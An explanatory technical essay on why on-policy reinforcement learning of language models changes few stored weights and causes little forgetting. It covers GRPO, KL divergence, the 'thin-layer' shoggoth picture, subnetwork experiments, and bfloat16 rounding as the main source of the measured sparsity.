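# Sparse Parameter Updates and Low Forgetting in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning of Language Models

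## What is the thin-layer picture, and what would count as evidence for it?

On-policy reinforcement learning trains a language model on answers it has produced itself. Developers sample answers from the current model, score them, and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. They do this after the model has learned to predict a very large body of text. In 2025 several research groups reported that this training changes few of a model's parameters and leaves more of its earlier abilities intact than supervised fine-tuning, the main alternative.

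Those reports bear on the older question of how much of the original text predictor remains in a chat assistant. One common view is that nearly all of it remains and the assistant is a thin layer on top. Whether the reports support this view, as they appear to, depends on what "thin" means and on which earlier model the researchers compared the trained one with.

### From text predictor to assistant

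A language model uses a large array of numbers, called weights, to turn a passage of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In pretraining, developers adjust the weights so that the model predicts the next token across an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. The result is a base model, which continues documents. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares how two models respond to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush and then continues with state governors, an internet gambling act and the calendar of 2009, as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, which has also been through post-training (everything after pretraining), names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms, and stops.

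Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers raise the probability that the model gives to example answers for a set of prompts. Lambert credits this stage mainly with teaching the question-and-answer format. Reinforcement learning follows, and its two main forms differ in where the reward comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a separate reward model to predict those comparisons and score new answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks whether the answer is right, for instance by running code or comparing a number with the correct one.

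Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set the two training losses side by side. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for a whole answer and $\pi(y|x)$ for the probability that the model gives to that answer. SFT minimises the cross-entropy on given answers, here averaged over $N$ pairs of a prompt $x_i$ and an answer $y_i$:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \pi(y_i|x_i), \qquad \text{each } y_i \text{ drawn from } \pi_\beta$$

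Policy-gradient reinforcement learning minimises

$$L_{\text{RL}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i \ln \pi(y_i|x_i), \qquad \text{each } y_i \text{ drawn from } \pi$$

The two sums differ mainly in where the answers come from, which is written to the right of each sum. In SFT they come from $\pi_\beta$, an outside source such as human writers or another model, while in reinforcement learning they come from $\pi$, the model being trained, which is what "on-policy" means. The other difference is the advantage $A_i$, a factor that is positive for answers that scored better than the model's other attempts at the same prompt and negative for those that scored worse. Training code treats the samples and their advantages as fixed and differentiates only the log-probability.

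Suppose an example answer in the SFT data has a wording that the model gives probability 0.001. The loss on it is $-\ln 0.001$, about 6.9, and training raises its probability until it becomes likely, even if the model already had another correct way to answer. In reinforcement learning with eight samples per prompt, that wording appears among the samples less than 1% of the time, so the update is usually based only on other answers.

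The two losses are still closely related. If the advantage is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, reinforcement learning becomes SFT on the model's own correct answers. Shenfeld and colleagues use this variant to determine which of the two differences is responsible for their results.

Many of the experiments in this literature use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which the DeepSeekMath paper introduced. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt, scores them, and computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers is right (rewards 1, 0, 0, 0), the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and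 the prompt contributes nothing to the policy gradient.

The method has two ways to limit how far the model moves. Clipping stops an answer from contributing to the update once its probability has moved in the intended direction past the edge of a narrow band around its old value. An optional penalty discourages distance from a reference model, usually the model from the previous stage. Shenfeld and colleagues left this penalty out, which makes their results more informative, because the penalty would itself have pushed the model to stay close to the earlier one.

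In practice, "on-policy" is an approximation. Large training runs generate answers on one set of machines and update weights on another, and Lambert notes that the answers therefore often come from a slightly older copy of the model.

### Changed from what?

Post-training has several stages, so how much training changed the model depends on which earlier model we compare it with. The base model is the output of pretraining, and the starting model is the checkpoint from which a given stage begins. They are the same when developers run reinforcement learning directly on a base model, but more often the starting model has already been through SFT and perhaps RLHF.

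Published papers blur the distinction between a pretrained model and the model that reinforcement learning starts from. Shenfeld and colleagues write of the "base" model throughout, but their language experiments begin from Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions. Their measurements show how far reinforcement learning moved an existing assistant, not how far that assistant was from the pretrained text predictor. If a thin layer exists, it was already in place before their first training step.

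The starting model also seems to affect results. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon et al., 2026) counts the test items that a model gets right before a training stage and wrong after it, and the reverse. Post-training base models brought moderate to large gains on mathematics and logic, with low to moderate forgetting. For models that were already instruction-tuned, gains and losses were both small with little training data and mixed with a lot. Low forgetting could therefore reflect the method, the starting model or a short run.

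### Measuring how far the outputs have moved

The standard yardstick for a change in a model's outputs is the KL divergence. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same possible answers,

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Its value depends on which distribution comes first. Here forward KL means $D_{KL}(\text{starting}\,\|\,\text{trained})$ and reverse KL means $D_{KL}(\text{trained}\,\|\,\text{starting})$.

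Suppose a prompt asks for a short script without naming a programming language. The starting model answers in Python half the time and in JavaScript the other half. After training, it answers in Python 99 times in 100.

- Forward KL: $0.5\ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.01) \approx 1.61$ nats.
- Reverse KL: $0.99\ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01\ln(0.01/0.5) \approx 0.64$ nats.

If training removed JavaScript altogether, forward KL would be infinite, while reverse KL would be only $\ln 2$, about 0.69. Forward KL is large when the trained model has dropped something that the starting model often did. If training instead moved the model from 99 per cent Python to an even split, the two KL values from the original example would swap, because reverse KL is large when the trained model often does something that the starting model rarely did.

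Researchers cannot sum over every possible answer to a real prompt, so they estimate KL divergence by sampling answers from the first distribution and averaging the difference between the two models' log-probabilities. The estimate applies only to the prompts they used. In Lambert's account of why SFT and reinforcement learning behave differently, "forward" and "reverse" refer to the order of the trained model and a target, such as the example answers or the best possible policy, rather than the trained model and the starting model. "Reinforcement learning minimises reverse KL" can therefore refer to divergence from either the target or the starting model.

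### The mask

According to the thin-layer picture, post-training adds a shallow assistant character to a language model and leaves the base model's dispositions mostly intact beneath it. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, which is different from an ability. A model may be able to write an insult but have no tendency to do so.

A well-known meme illustrates the thin-layer picture. According to Know Your Meme's *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, a Twitter user called @TetraspaceWest posted two drawings of a shoggoth, a shapeless, many-eyed monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, on 30 December 2022. One was labeled "GPT-3". The other, labeled "GPT-3 + RLHF", showed the same creature holding up a small smiley-face mask. In a February 2023 version, which Lambert describes in *What's With the Shoggoths?*, the monster stood for pretraining, a human face for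 supervised fine-tuning, and a smiley on a stick for RLHF.

The drawing suggests a hidden creature with plans of its own, but the thin-layer picture doesn't require one. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) treats the hidden creature as one extreme on a range of views. At the other extreme it places the operating-system view, in which the underlying network is a neutral engine that simulates characters, and post-training mostly settles which character it simulates. The thin-layer picture is compatible with both. In a March 2023 LessWrong post, *Why do we assume there is a “real” shoggoth behind the LLM?*, Robert_AIZI objected that there may be no single coherent entity under the mask. Even then, the layer could be thin, as long as the base model's many characters can still be called up.

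The thin-layer picture is easy to confuse with the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. *LIMA*, a 2023 paper, proposed that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining and that alignment teaches it which format to use. Lambert thinks this claim about abilities is wrong for today's heavily trained models. The thin-layer picture could still be right, because reinforcement learning might teach a model a good deal of new mathematics and leave its older tendencies unchanged.

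People look to weight changes for evidence largely because they are easier to measure than dispositions. With an open model, anyone who has the weights from before and after training can subtract one from the other. The reasoning is that adding a mask to the base model should take only a small change, whereas rebuilding its character should change weights throughout the network. Low forgetting is used as evidence in a similar way. If training had reworked the base model's mechanisms, one would expect damage to abilities unrelated to the new task, so an absence of damage suggests that those mechanisms are still in use. Marks and colleagues make a version of this inference: they expect their account to hold better the less a model learns during reinforcement learning and the more of its computation it inherits from the base model. Du and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence inside the networks.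 They compared base and post-trained models and found that post-training does not move the places where factual knowledge is stored.

Each of these inferences moves from something measurable to something about character, and the move is easy to miss because the same word describes both.

### Three things "thin" can mean

An update is **thin in weights** if training leaves most stored weights unchanged or changes each of them very little. In that case, most entries in the checkpoints from before and after training will match, or the differences will be tiny. By itself this implies little about behaviour. In a network whose output layer has a bias term for each token, making one of those terms large enough causes the model to emit only that token, even though a single weight has changed. Conversely, reordering a layer's hidden units along with their connections moves almost every weight but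 leaves the outputs exactly the same. Real training does neither, but Shenfeld and colleagues saw a milder form of the mismatch, with large weight changes that caused no forgetting and small ones that did.

**Thin in outputs** means that the trained model's answers are ones the starting model would have been fairly likely to give. If so, the KL divergence between the two models should be small. But the divergence is averaged over a set of prompts, so a small average can hide a change that few people would call small. If a model refused a certain dangerous request 99 times in 100 before training and grants it 99 times in 100 afterward, the divergence on that prompt is about 4.5 nats in either direction, which is very large. If that request is one prompt in a test set of 10,000 and nothing else has changed, the average is only 0.00045 nats.

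Forgetting benchmarks also count as evidence, as a coarser check on outputs that measures whether a model still answers old questions correctly. A model that shares what it knows with anyone and one that has become very selective about whom it helps can get the same score on a chemistry test, so a low forgetting score rules out less than it may seem to.

**Thin in character.** The thin-layer picture proper is that the assistant is new and the base model's dispositions remain underneath. It predicts that the old tendencies will return when the cues that elicit the assistant are missing, such as the chat format, or after a little further training unrelated to those tendencies. Evidence for or against it has to come from comparing the trained model's behaviour with the base model's, because a comparison with an instruction-tuned starting model tests something else.

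Marks and colleagues report observations both for and against the thin-layer picture. When Claude Opus 4.6 was asked for a poem about cats without chat formatting, it wrote no poem and continued the text as though it were part of a programming notebook file, as one would expect of a base model. They also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message, written in the user's voice, in which a coin flip decides between a harmless probability puzzle (heads) and a script for poisoning a city's water supply (tails), and had the model continue the user's sentence just before the result. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 variants of the experiment, its pretrained model typically gave the two outcomes about even odds. The preference came from post-training, and it appeared even though the model was continuing the user's text rather than writing as the assistant.

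## How many weights does reinforcement learning change?

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared ten models released on Hugging Face with the checkpoints from which their last training stage began. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights had the same value before and after RL, compared with only 6% to 15% for SFT.

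The developers used full fine-tuning, in which every training step can change every weight, so nothing in the training prevented those weights from changing.

### Counting unchanged weights

Write $\theta^0$ for a model's $n$ weights before a training stage and $\theta^1$ for the same weights afterward. Mukherjee and colleagues define update sparsity as

$$\text{sparsity}(\theta^0, \theta^1) = 1 - \frac{\|\theta^1 - \theta^0\|_0}{n}$$

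where $\|\cdot\|_0$ is the number of entries that are not zero. If a model has 1,000 weights and 200 of them differ after training, the sparsity is 0.8, or 80%. The trained model isn't itself sparse, because the unchanged weights keep their old values and do not become zero.

All of the models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. To allow for this limited precision, Mukherjee and colleagues treat two values as equal when they differ by no more than 0.00001. (The format also rounds small changes away before anyone can count them, which is a separate reason to doubt the count.)

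The tolerance is the same for every weight, whatever its size, so a weight that doubles from 0.000008 to 0.000016 still counts as unchanged. An appendix repeats the count with tolerances down to 0.00000001. The share of unchanged weights barely falls in a GRPO-trained DeepSeekMath model, from 68.5% to 68.1%, but it falls from 96.0% to 71.8% in the model at the top of the range and from 80.8% to 52.5% in another. The weights behind these drops did change in storage, by less than the original tolerance, so I would trust the stricter count more.

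### The released models

The table gives both counts for eight of the ten models and only the looser one for a ninth.

| Training method | Trains on the model's own samples? | Starting model | Unchanged (tolerance 0.00001) | Unchanged (tolerance 0.00000001) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | DeepSeekMath 7B, instruction-tuned | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| PPO | Yes | Mistral 7B after SFT | 80.8% | 52.5% |
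| PRIME | Yes | Eurus 2 7B after SFT | 77.0% | 75.3% |
| DPO | No | Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| DPO | No | Tülu 3 70B after SFT | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| KTO | No | Eurus 7B after SFT | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| KTO | No | Llama 3 8B after SFT | 81.2% | not given |
| SimPO | No | Llama 3 8B after SFT | 86.5% | 79.5% |
| ORPO | No | Mistral 7B, base model | 76.9% | 73.2% |

The tenth is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with GRPO directly from a base model and which had 86.0% of its weights unchanged.

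PPO (proximal policy optimization) is an older method related to GRPO, and PRIME is a method that also rewards the intermediate steps of an answer. Both sample answers from the model as it trains. The other four methods learn from a fixed collection of answers. DPO (direct preference optimization), for example, trains on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. KTO learns from single answers labeled good or bad. SimPO resembles DPO but leaves out the comparison with a reference model, and ORPO combines SFT and preference training in one stage.

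Six of the ten models were not trained with on-policy reinforcement learning. Mukherjee and colleagues call all seven methods reinforcement learning, but "preference training" is a better name for the four that never sample from the model. If models trained on fixed data also leave most of their weights unchanged, on-policy sampling can't be the whole reason for the sparsity.

The lower end of the range is also less reliable than it looks, because the appendix includes another ORPO model, mistral-orpo-alpha, with only 53.2% of its weights unchanged at the looser tolerance. The main table also has a smaller error. It assigns the 86.5% for SimPO to a model that started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, but the appendix gives that model 76.4% and gives 86.5% to the one that started from an SFT version of Llama 3 8B, as does the table above. The paper also observes that larger models in the same family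 tend to change less, but Tülu 3 is the only family in the table with two sizes.

### What the comparison with SFT can show

For the SFT figures, Mukherjee and colleagues compared pretrained models with their SFT versions. After SFT, 6.8% of the weights in Tülu 3 8B were the same as in its base model, Llama 3.1 8B. The figure was 15.3% for Tülu 3 70B and 10.3% for Eurus 2.

Their chart compares these SFT figures with figures for the later stage, which match the strict count in the appendix almost exactly (76.0% for Tülu 3 8B, for instance, where the looser count gives 81.4%). The SFT figures probably use the strict tolerance too. If so, comparing "68.5% to 96.0%" with "6% to 15%" mixes two different tolerances. The gap is still very large on the chart's own numbers, with 68.1% to 87.5% of weights unchanged in the later stage, against 6.8% to 15.3% in SFT.

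This gap is between two stages of a pipeline, though. The later stage starts from the assistant that SFT produced and usually uses different data, a different number of steps and a different learning rate (which controls the size of each step). The two methods were never run on the same task from the same starting model, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap comes from the method.

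In Tülu 3 8B, SFT changed about 93% of the weights and DPO then changed about 24%. DPO could have returned a weight to exactly its pretrained value only by coincidence, so the finished assistant very likely differs from its base model in around nine weights out of ten. Measured by the number of weights changed, post-training as a whole is not a thin layer over the base model, though its last stage is.

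The number of changed weights doesn't measure how far each weight moved. SFT might have changed most weights only slightly, and a stage that changes a tenth as many weights could move them ten times as far. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sparse updates might be why reinforcement learning preserves earlier abilities, but they did not measure forgetting.

### Where the changes are

In the DPO and PRIME models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined layer by layer, the changed weights were spread fairly evenly across all the layers and across the different matrices within each layer. The exception was layer normalization, the small components that rescale the signal between larger computations, where almost no weights changed.

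They also measured the rank of the updates. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it contains. LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning, forces each update to have a low rank, so it can change every entry of a matrix but only along a few directions. Full fine-tuning with reinforcement learning or preference training changed few entries, but along nearly all directions. In the four models they checked, the average rank of the updates was 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum.

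I don't think this tells us much about how complicated the update is. Random changes to a fifth of the entries of a large matrix would almost certainly have full rank too. Rank also counts a direction with a tiny change the same as one with a large change, so an update could have nearly all of its effect in a few directions, with faint noise in the rest, and still reach 99%. The result does show that these updates are not literally low-rank, but it could still be that only a few directions matter for behaviour.

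### Retraining only the weights that changed

If training changes only a fifth of the weights, the other four-fifths may never have been needed. Mukherjee and colleagues found some evidence for this in a PRIME run with 21 intermediate checkpoints. They report that about 72% of the weights never changed, 8% changed but later returned to their original values, and 20% had changed by the end. Their main table gives 77.0% unchanged for the released PRIME model, close to but not the same as the 80% these shares imply. Between consecutive checkpoints, only about 7% of weights changed on average.

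They tested the idea in four steps.

1. Train the starting model $\theta_{\text{init}}$ in the ordinary way, to get a fully trained model $\theta_{\text{full}}$.
2. Compare the two and build a mask $m$, with a 1 for every weight that changed and a 0 for every weight that did not.
3. Return to $\theta_{\text{init}}$ and train again with the same data, the same settings and the same number of updates. Before each update, multiply the gradient by the mask, so that the weights marked 0 stay frozen. Call the result $\theta_{\text{sub}}$.
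4. Compare $\theta_{\text{sub}}$ with $\theta_{\text{full}}$, weight by weight and on test questions.

They conjectured that the two models would be nearly identical. This goes further than the lottery ticket hypothesis, a 2019 proposal that a large network contains a small part that can match the whole network's accuracy when trained alone. Under their conjecture, the small part would also end up with nearly the same weights as if the whole network had been trained.

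The experiment used DPO on Tülu 3 8B and PRIME on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. At the usual tolerance, the fully trained model and the model with frozen weights matched in 94.0% of their weights after DPO and 90.5% after PRIME. At a tolerance ten times looser, 0.0001, all of their weights matched. The model with frozen weights did at least as well on every test. After DPO, it averaged 41.9% over five reasoning and knowledge tests, against 40.3% for full training. After PRIME, it scored 72.2% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, against 69.8%, and most of the improvement came from the hardest problems. In the DPO experiment, the training loss was consistently lower with the frozen weights.

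The match in scores is good evidence that training doesn't need the frozen weights to move, but weaker evidence that freezing them helps. The gain on MATH500 is 12 problems out of 500, and the sampling error on each score is about two percentage points.

The 94.0% match in weights is less impressive than it seems, because it includes the frozen weights, which did not change in $\theta_{\text{full}}$ and could not change in $\theta_{\text{sub}}$. The share of matches among the weights that were free to move would be more informative, but Mukherjee and colleagues don't report how many weights the mask left free in these runs. If it was about 18.6%, the share that changed in the released Tülu model, then the 6.0% that failed to match make up about a third of the weights that could move. If the PRIME mask likewise matched the released PRIME model, the fraction is about two-fifths.

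The perfect match at the looser tolerance has a similar problem. The peak learning rate in both experiments was 0.0000005, so most weights may have changed by less than 0.0001. If the starting model also matches the fully trained one at that tolerance, we can learn very little from the perfect match. The paper does not report that comparison.

The experiment also doesn't include a run with a random mask of the same size. It shows that this particular set of weights is enough, but some other fifth of the weights might have worked just as well. Because the mask comes from a finished training run, it doesn't save any compute yet. Mukherjee and colleagues list finding the subnetwork early as future work.

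### Do different runs change the same weights?

If some fixed part of the pretrained model were responsible for learning in this way, separate training runs should change the same weights. Mukherjee and colleagues measured, for pairs of runs, the share of weights changed in one run that had also changed in the other. If each run changed a random set of weights, the expected share would be the fraction of all weights that the other run changed.

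The simplest pair of runs used DPO on Tülu 3 8B and differed only in the random seed. Each run changed 36.7% of the weights. Of the weights changed in one run, 60.5% also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. About 22% of all the model's weights changed in both runs, against 13.5% expected by chance, and each run changed about another 14.5% that the other did not.

The next comparison was between runs on different training data, one on Tülu's general preference data and the other on mathematics answers. The mathematics run changed fewer weights, 14.6% of the total. Of those, 67.1% also changed in the Tülu run, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. In the last comparison, the seed, data and algorithm all differed. Of the weights that a DPO run changed, 59.1% also changed in the released PRIME model, compared with 23.0% expected by chance. Both models started from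 the same SFT version of Eurus 2.

The overlap is well above chance, and Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that developers could use this to save compute, for example by finding part of the subnetwork with DPO and reusing it in a PPO run, which takes more compute. They describe the structure as "at least partially transferrable," which seems fair. But when two runs differ only in their random seed, about 40% of the weights that each one changes are not changed by the other, so I would not say that reinforcement learning always uses the same subnetwork.

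The chance baseline is also weak because it assumes that every weight is equally likely to change. Small weights, for example, may be more likely to register a change in any run because they can store finer adjustments. Overlap would then exceed the baseline even if those weights had no special role in the task. A better test would compare the runs with randomly selected weights of similar sizes.

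The share of weights left unchanged also evidently depends on training settings such as batch size. The DPO runs that differed only in their seed left 63.3% of the weights unchanged, compared with 81.4% in the released Tülu 3 8B DPO model, even though they started from the same SFT model and used the Tülu preference data.

### Why are so few weights changed?

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the sparsity does not come from the optional KL penalty on distance from a reference model. When they trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, 69.8% of the weights stayed the same with the penalty and 68.8% without it. SimPO, which has no such term, also gave sparse updates. They reach the same conclusion about gradient clipping, which caps the overall size of an update, but give no separate figures for it.

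Sparse updates don't seem to require earlier supervised fine-tuning, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero had none. Longer training changes more weights, but in the reported experiments this effect weakened as a run went on.

They favour the explanation that training on answers the model already finds likely should require little change to its weights. On-policy methods meet this condition automatically, because the model wrote the answers. Methods such as DPO can meet it too if developers first run SFT on the same data, so that the model already finds the answers likely when preference training begins. This would explain the sparse updates in models that never trained on their own samples.

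Rejection sampling, which is SFT on the model's own correct answers, tested the effect of SFT on familiar data. It left about 90% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's weights unchanged (90.0% in the text, 91.2% in the table). RAFT++, an iterated version of the method from earlier work, left 69.4% unchanged. The test of preference training on unfamiliar data used Zephyr 7B, a model trained with DPO, in which only 6.8% of the weights were unchanged (7.7% in the table).

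I find the rejection-sampling result the more convincing of the two. It uses the ordinary SFT loss and the updates are still sparse, so that loss doesn't always produce dense updates. Training a second copy of the model on outside answers, with the same learning rate and number of steps, would have made the result even more convincing.

The Zephyr result is harder to interpret because the paper doesn't list the checkpoint Zephyr was compared with. If it was the original pretrained model, the count would include any changes SFT made before DPO began. The same table has another dense DPO result, 6.8% for a Llama 3.1 8B model. That is identical to the SFT figure in the row above, and the text doesn't describe the DPO run.

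One row of their main table seems to contradict the explanation. The ORPO model was trained from base Mistral 7B, with no prior SFT, on a fixed set of preference data, and 76.9% of its weights were unchanged. By their definition, that data should have been unfamiliar and the update should have been dense. Even mistral-orpo-alpha, with 53.2% of its weights unchanged, is far above the 6% to 15% they found for SFT. They do not discuss the discrepancy. ORPO's developers may have used a small learning rate or a short run, which would point to a cause that none of these tests isolated.

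Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge some of this. Because reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, they varied one factor at a time and sometimes had to rely on public checkpoints. They say the sparsity may come from several factors acting together. Familiar data is probably one of them, but I don't think their experiments establish that it is the main one.

They also never varied the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, though it strongly affects how many weights change. Most developers use AdamW, which scales each weight's step according to how large that weight's recent gradients have been, so a weight with consistently tiny gradients can still take steps about as large as any other weight's. Under plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the step is proportional to the gradient, so such a weight hardly moves. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) reports reinforcement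 learning runs in which SGD changed fewer than 0.02% of a model's weights, less than a thousandth as many as AdamW. In a model with 8 billion weights, that is fewer than 1.6 million. SGD still matched or outperformed AdamW on the tasks.

Mukherjee and colleagues call the sparsity "intrinsic" in their May 2025 preprint, *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, meaning that nobody added a term to the training to encourage it, which is true. The abstract on the NeurIPS 2025 page keeps the word, along with the claim that only 5% to 30% of weights change. But the share of changed weights varies by a factor of more than 1,000 with the choice of optimizer, while the scores stay about the same. The 20% or so that changes under AdamW therefore can't be the share the model needed to change to learn the task, and most of those changes may have contributed very little.

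## Is the sparsity real, or an effect of rounding?

The share of unchanged weights depends on both the optimizer and the number format, because bfloat16 rounds away any change that is small enough. If most changes in a training run are that small, the count of unchanged weights reflects the format more than it reflects reinforcement learning. Several groups tested this in 2025 and 2026 and found that the sparsity largely disappears in a finer format or at a higher learning rate, but they disagree about what remains to be explained.

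### How a small change disappears

A bfloat16 number has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the number's rough size, and seven for the mantissa, which sets its position between one power of two and the next. Seven bits allow $2^7 = 128$ positions, so there are 128 values from 1 up to 2, spaced 0.0078 apart, and 128 from 8 up to 16, spaced 0.0625 apart. The spacing grows with the number and is between about 0.4% and 0.8% of it.

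A weight of 0.01 lies between $2^{-7}$ (about 0.0078) and $2^{-6}$ (about 0.0156), so the spacing there is

$$\frac{2^{-7}}{128} = 2^{-14} \approx 0.000061$$

The closest available value to 0.01 is 0.010010, and its neighbours are 0.009949 and 0.010071. Rounding picks the nearest value, so the stored weight changes only if training moves it more than halfway to a neighbour, which is about 0.00003. That takes about ten steps of 0.000003 in the same direction, but only one step of 0.0001.

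Whether ten small steps can add up depends on the precision of the stored weights. If developers keep the weights only in bfloat16, each small step rounds back to the old value, so the weight never changes. In mixed-precision training, the usual arrangement, the optimizer updates a master copy of the weights in float32, which has 23 mantissa bits. After each step, the software rounds this copy to bfloat16 for the model to compute with. Near 0.01, float32 values are only about 0.0000000009 apart, and a step of 0.000003 is more than 3,000 times that gap. The small steps therefore accumulate in the master copy, and the bfloat16 copy changes once their total passes 0.00003.

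### The learning rate sets the size of a step

Under AdamW, a weight's step is

$$\Delta w = \eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\hat m$ is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, $\hat v$ is a running average of their squares, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a weight's gradient is the same at every step, $\hat m$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ have the same size, and the step is almost exactly the learning rate. The step shrinks when the gradient keeps changing sign, because the average $\hat m$ then falls towards zero.

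Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, used this to predict which weights can change. They prove that, with the default settings, no step exceeds ten times the learning rate. They expect typical steps to be close to the learning rate, though they did not measure this during training. They approximate the rounding threshold as the weight's size divided by 256, which gives 13 steps rather than ten for the weight in the example. A typical step should then change the rounded value only for weights smaller than about $256\eta$.

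| Learning rate | Full-size steps in one direction before a weight of 0.01 changes | Weight size below which a single step usually shows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | about 30 | 0.00026 |
| 0.000003 | about 10 | 0.00077 |
| 0.00001 | about 3 | 0.0026 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.026 |

Few weights in a language model are small enough to pass this test at the learning rates common in reinforcement learning. In five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, Miahi and Belilovsky found median weight sizes between about 0.010 and 0.018. Between 94.8% and 97.6% of the weights were larger than 0.00077. Based on size alone, about 95% to 98% of stored weights should stay the same in any one step at a learning rate of 0.000003. At 0.0001, by the same estimate, one step would change more than half the weights in each model.

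### What happens in a single step

To check the prediction, Miahi and Belilovsky trained the instruction-tuned versions of these models with GRPO on competition mathematics problems, for 400 steps at a learning rate of 0.000003. After each step, they compared the bfloat16 weights bit by bit with the previous step's. On average, about 99% of the weights had not changed, and the figure stayed above 98% at every step. The average is a little higher than expected from the sizes alone, probably because some gradients change sign and because a weight that starts in the middle of its rounding interval must move further before its rounded value changes.

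They also found that about 99% of the gradients were not zero. Nearly every weight gets a signal at every step, but most of the resulting updates are too small to change the stored value after rounding. This rules out the simplest explanation of the sparsity, that reinforcement learning sends no signal to most of the network.

The learning rate also had the predicted effect. It rose from zero to its full value over the first 20 steps of each run, and the share of weights changing per step peaked just as this warm-up ended. In a separate sweep, higher learning rates changed more weights, but training became unstable above about 0.000005. Miahi and Belilovsky conclude that the learning rates at which reinforcement learning works are also the ones at which most updates are lost to rounding.

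They studied this because the machines that generate answers need a fresh copy of the weights after every few updates, and a full bfloat16 copy of a model with 7 billion weights takes 14 gigabytes. In a live training run at the lower learning rate of 0.000001, they sent only the weights that had changed, which took 108 megabytes on average. The receiving machines rebuilt the trainer's bfloat16 weights exactly. In one sense, then, the sparsity is real, because about 99% of the weights in the copy that generates answers have the same bits as before.

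Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied the same transfer problem in *SparseRL-Sync*. They trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights using GRPO, kept the master weights in float32, and measured the share of weights that changed from one transfer to the next in each format. The share was 99.5% in float32, 2.4% in FP16 (a 16-bit format with ten mantissa bits), 0.61% in bfloat16 and 0.07% in an 8-bit format. Only the rounding differed between these measurements, so the same step can look almost completely dense or almost completely sparse depending on the format.

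The bfloat16 figure hardly depended on the training recipe. It was between 0.60% and 0.70% in all five set-ups, which included asynchronous training and training on tasks with several rounds of action. In four models with 8 billion to 671 billion weights, at least 98% of stored weights were unchanged from the first transfer onward. The changes were also spread widely, with only about 5% to 6% of the model's weight tensors (the separate arrays that make up the network) unchanged in a given step.

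### Removing the rounding

If rounding causes the sparsity, training in a finer format should remove it. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training in bfloat16 gave sparse updates, while the same training in float32 gave identical performance with no sparsity. Their main text gives no figures for this result, but the float32 count from Hu and colleagues supports it.

The bfloat16 and float32 runs scored the same, although the bfloat16 run discarded a great many tiny changes that the float32 run kept. Those changes evidently did little for the task. The float32 count of changed weights is therefore no better than the bfloat16 count as a measure of how much a model has changed. For a weight near 0.01, float32 can register a change of one part in ten million, so "99.5% of weights changed" includes a vast number of changes far too small to matter individually.

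The other way to remove the effect is to take larger steps. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, raised the learning rate so that updates previously lost to rounding would register. They report that the sparsity largely disappeared, but again give no figures. It would be useful to know whether the model still learned the task at that rate, given the instability that Miahi and Belilovsky saw at learning rates above 0.000005.

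### From one step to a whole run

The figure of 99% unchanged is for one step, while the 68.5% to 96.0% that Mukherjee and colleagues reported is for a training stage, from its first checkpoint to its last. The two measures can differ widely, and neither can be calculated from the other.

If each step changed a new random 1% of the weights, about 72% would be unchanged after 32 steps and only about 2% after 400. Miahi and Belilovsky compared weights 32 steps apart and found more than 97% unchanged, so the same weights must be changing repeatedly. Hu and colleagues observed this repetition in their 30-billion-weight model. In a typical weight tensor, about half of the weights that changed at the second transfer they tracked had also changed at the first. Within ten transfers, the share that had changed before rose to about three-quarters.

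Rounding could explain why these positions form what Hu and colleagues describe as a persistent "hot" subspace, even if the model does not rely on them for learning. The stored values of very small weights can change at almost any step, while those of most other weights seldom do. A master weight that has just crossed a rounding boundary is also close enough to cross back, so its stored value can flip between two neighbouring values many times. This flipping may account for some of the 8% of weights that changed and later returned to their original values in the PRIME run described earlier.

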